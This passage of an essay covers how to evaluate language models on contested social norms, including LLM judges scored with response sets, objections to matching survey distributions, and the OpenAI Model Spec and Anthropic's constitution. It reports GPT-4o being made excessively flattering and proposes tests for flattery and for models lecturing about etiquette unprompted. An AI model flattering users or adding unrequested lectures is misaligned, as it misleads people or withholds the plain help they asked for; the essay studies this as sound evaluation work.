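In the easy-going town, 30 of the 50 people who accept both answers tick "fine" when they have to choose. With response sets, 80 people there accept "fine" and 70 accept "not fine", so both answers have majority support, while only "fine" has it in the town with firm views. A model that advises staying seated will annoy 60 hosts in the town with firm views, but only 30 in the easy-going one.

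Guerdan and colleagues developed this method to check language models that judge other models' replies, as GPT-4 did in the tests of *taarof*. A judge model might agree with people about which answers are reasonable but pick a different one when it has to choose. It would then look less accurate than it is, and a worse judge could score higher. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with the standard single-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

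*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judge models gave inconsistent scores to the same text in different runs, and describes the worst cases as almost arbitrary. An evaluator who has people rate items twice should have the judge model rate them twice too.

### Objections to the rules

Scoring a model on how closely it matches the distribution of people's answers can legitimize an unjust norm. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers approve of a host who makes lower-caste guests eat outside. A model that matched the villagers' answers would recommend this more often than not. Sorensen and colleagues accept that matching gives common opinions more weight even when they are harmful, and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. It also helps to score the model's reports of people's views separately from its recommendations, because a model can report the villagers' views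 accurately and still refuse to recommend the arrangement.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a bare statistic can also influence people. Someone who reads that 60% approve may take it as permission. But an accurate figure can also weaken a norm that survives because people overestimate its support. If villagers believe that 90% approve, learning that 40% object might encourage some of them to speak up. Either way, excluding an answer as unjust is a moral decision that no survey of the village could settle, so the evaluator should publish the decision and the reason for it.

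Scoring each group separately can reward stereotypes. Suppose 30 of the 40 people from the hills object to a guest's help and 10 welcome it. If the correct answer for the group is its majority label, a model that believes all hill people object gets full marks. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people in them, and suggest also looking at combinations of attributes. In PACT, Borah and colleagues found that models more readily allowed personal preferences in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and insisted more on the norm in much of Asia and the Middle East. Changing the country moved the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The researchers caution that this pattern may reflect stereotypes and shouldn't be taken as a fact about the countries.

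Evaluators can penalise stereotyping by comparing the model's predictions with the spread of answers inside each group. A model that predicts that everyone in the hills will object would then be 25 percentage points off. Evaluators can also include people who differ from their neighbours. If a host from the hills has said that she likes guests to help, a good model should advise the guest to help her, whatever it predicts for the other 39 people. Gordon and colleagues avoid part of the problem by modelling individual jurors instead of groups. Their predictions of individual ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained only on the combined ratings.

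Acceptable sets have the opposite weakness, because they can excuse almost anything. A model could answer every question by saying that some people would mind and others wouldn't. Sorensen and colleagues mention false balance, and propose requiring a minimum level of support for each answer and counting unreasonable answers as well as missing ones. Suppose an evaluator requires 20% support, and 97 of 100 people object to a guest reading the host's letters. A reply that presents both views covers every acceptable answer, but half of what it presents has too little support to be acceptable. On the question about plates, the same kind of reply would get full marks. Mixing contested items with items on which nearly everyone agrees therefore reveals whether a model always says opinions differ.

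A fixed threshold would exclude the view of a religious minority of 10%, even on a question that matters a great deal to its members and hardly at all to anyone else. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would allow a model to mention such a view without exaggerating how common it is.

Any of these rules can also be applied to a sample that doesn't represent any particular population. The 100 townspeople might all be students, as most participants in the Global Study of Everyday Norms were. Even if the 100 were chosen at random, a 60–40 split among them would be compatible with anything from about 50% to 70% approval in the whole town. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose distribution a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match, and point out that many open-ended questions have no survey data. A jury makes the choice of whose views to count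 visible but doesn't justify it, since an evaluator can pick jurors who will give the verdict the evaluator wants.

Evaluators should limit their claims to the populations they surveyed. An evaluator who surveyed students in Lahore can report how well a model predicts those students' answers, with a margin of error. Scoring the same models against several populations would show whether their ranking depends on the sample. For a model's conduct, finding out whom it is dealing with often matters more than predicting survey answers, and evaluators can score that without choosing a population to represent humanity.

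### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default that models follow relevant social norms. A new subsection covers how to use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. A user can ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

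In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. As he describes the new version, a model facing an ambiguous request should try to cover the likely meanings and ask for clarification as needed. It may point out something the user would regret on reflection, such as sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. The model that asks fits this description better than the steady or random one.

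OpenAI also limits how far local expectations can change a model's behaviour. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec states that, except to comply with the law, localisation should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of default (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) defends having models follow a chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result. It argues that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. That is a reason to leave many choices to users, but it doesn't determine which norm a model should follow when the user and the host have different ones.

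Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue while the Spec relies on principles and rules, and thinks the contrast has grown. An evaluator can check whether a model follows a rule in a single case. Character is harder to judge from one case, because a considerate guest might clear the plates at one dinner and stay seated at the next. The evaluator would have to check whether the model's choices across many cases respond to what a considerate person would notice.

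Both approaches could use the same basic test, in which the evaluator changes one part of the guest's message at a time. For the town where only people from the hills object, a model that followed OpenAI's policy should respond roughly like this:

| Change to the guest's message | Predicted share who approve | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The guest seems to hope for a yes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
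| The guest asks for the best case for clearing the plates | Stays the same | Makes that case |
| The guest adds that the host is from the hills | Falls | Changes to staying seated |
| The guest would rather not get up | Stays the same | May change |

The first row tests for flattery, and the third for use of context. The last is the hardest to score because the user's wishes conflict with the host's expectations. Mowshowitz explains that users have to be explicit to override some of the Spec's principles, but can override a guideline implicitly. A tester would have to know whether the default about social norms requires an explicit override, and whether a guest who would rather not get up has said enough to override it.

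The tester also has to decide whose norms are relevant. When a Canadian asks about dinner at a colleague's house in Tehran, the host's customs seem more relevant than the user's, but a Canadian who is hosting an Iranian colleague might reasonably follow either. Each case needs ratings from members of the relevant community, with their own opinions recorded separately from what they expect others to think. The test should also include some harmful local norms, to check that the model keeps to its higher principles. Another useful control, from Cheng and colleagues' work on norms in conversation, is to include prompts to which the norm doesn't apply, which would expose a model that lectures people about etiquette when they only asked for a recipe.

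Publishing a policy doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' own specifications and reports significant gaps. One example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

The examples in the Spec would not be enough for such a test. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model could get all of those examples right and still be unable to advise a guest when 60 people would thank her for clearing the plates and 40 would rather she sat down.
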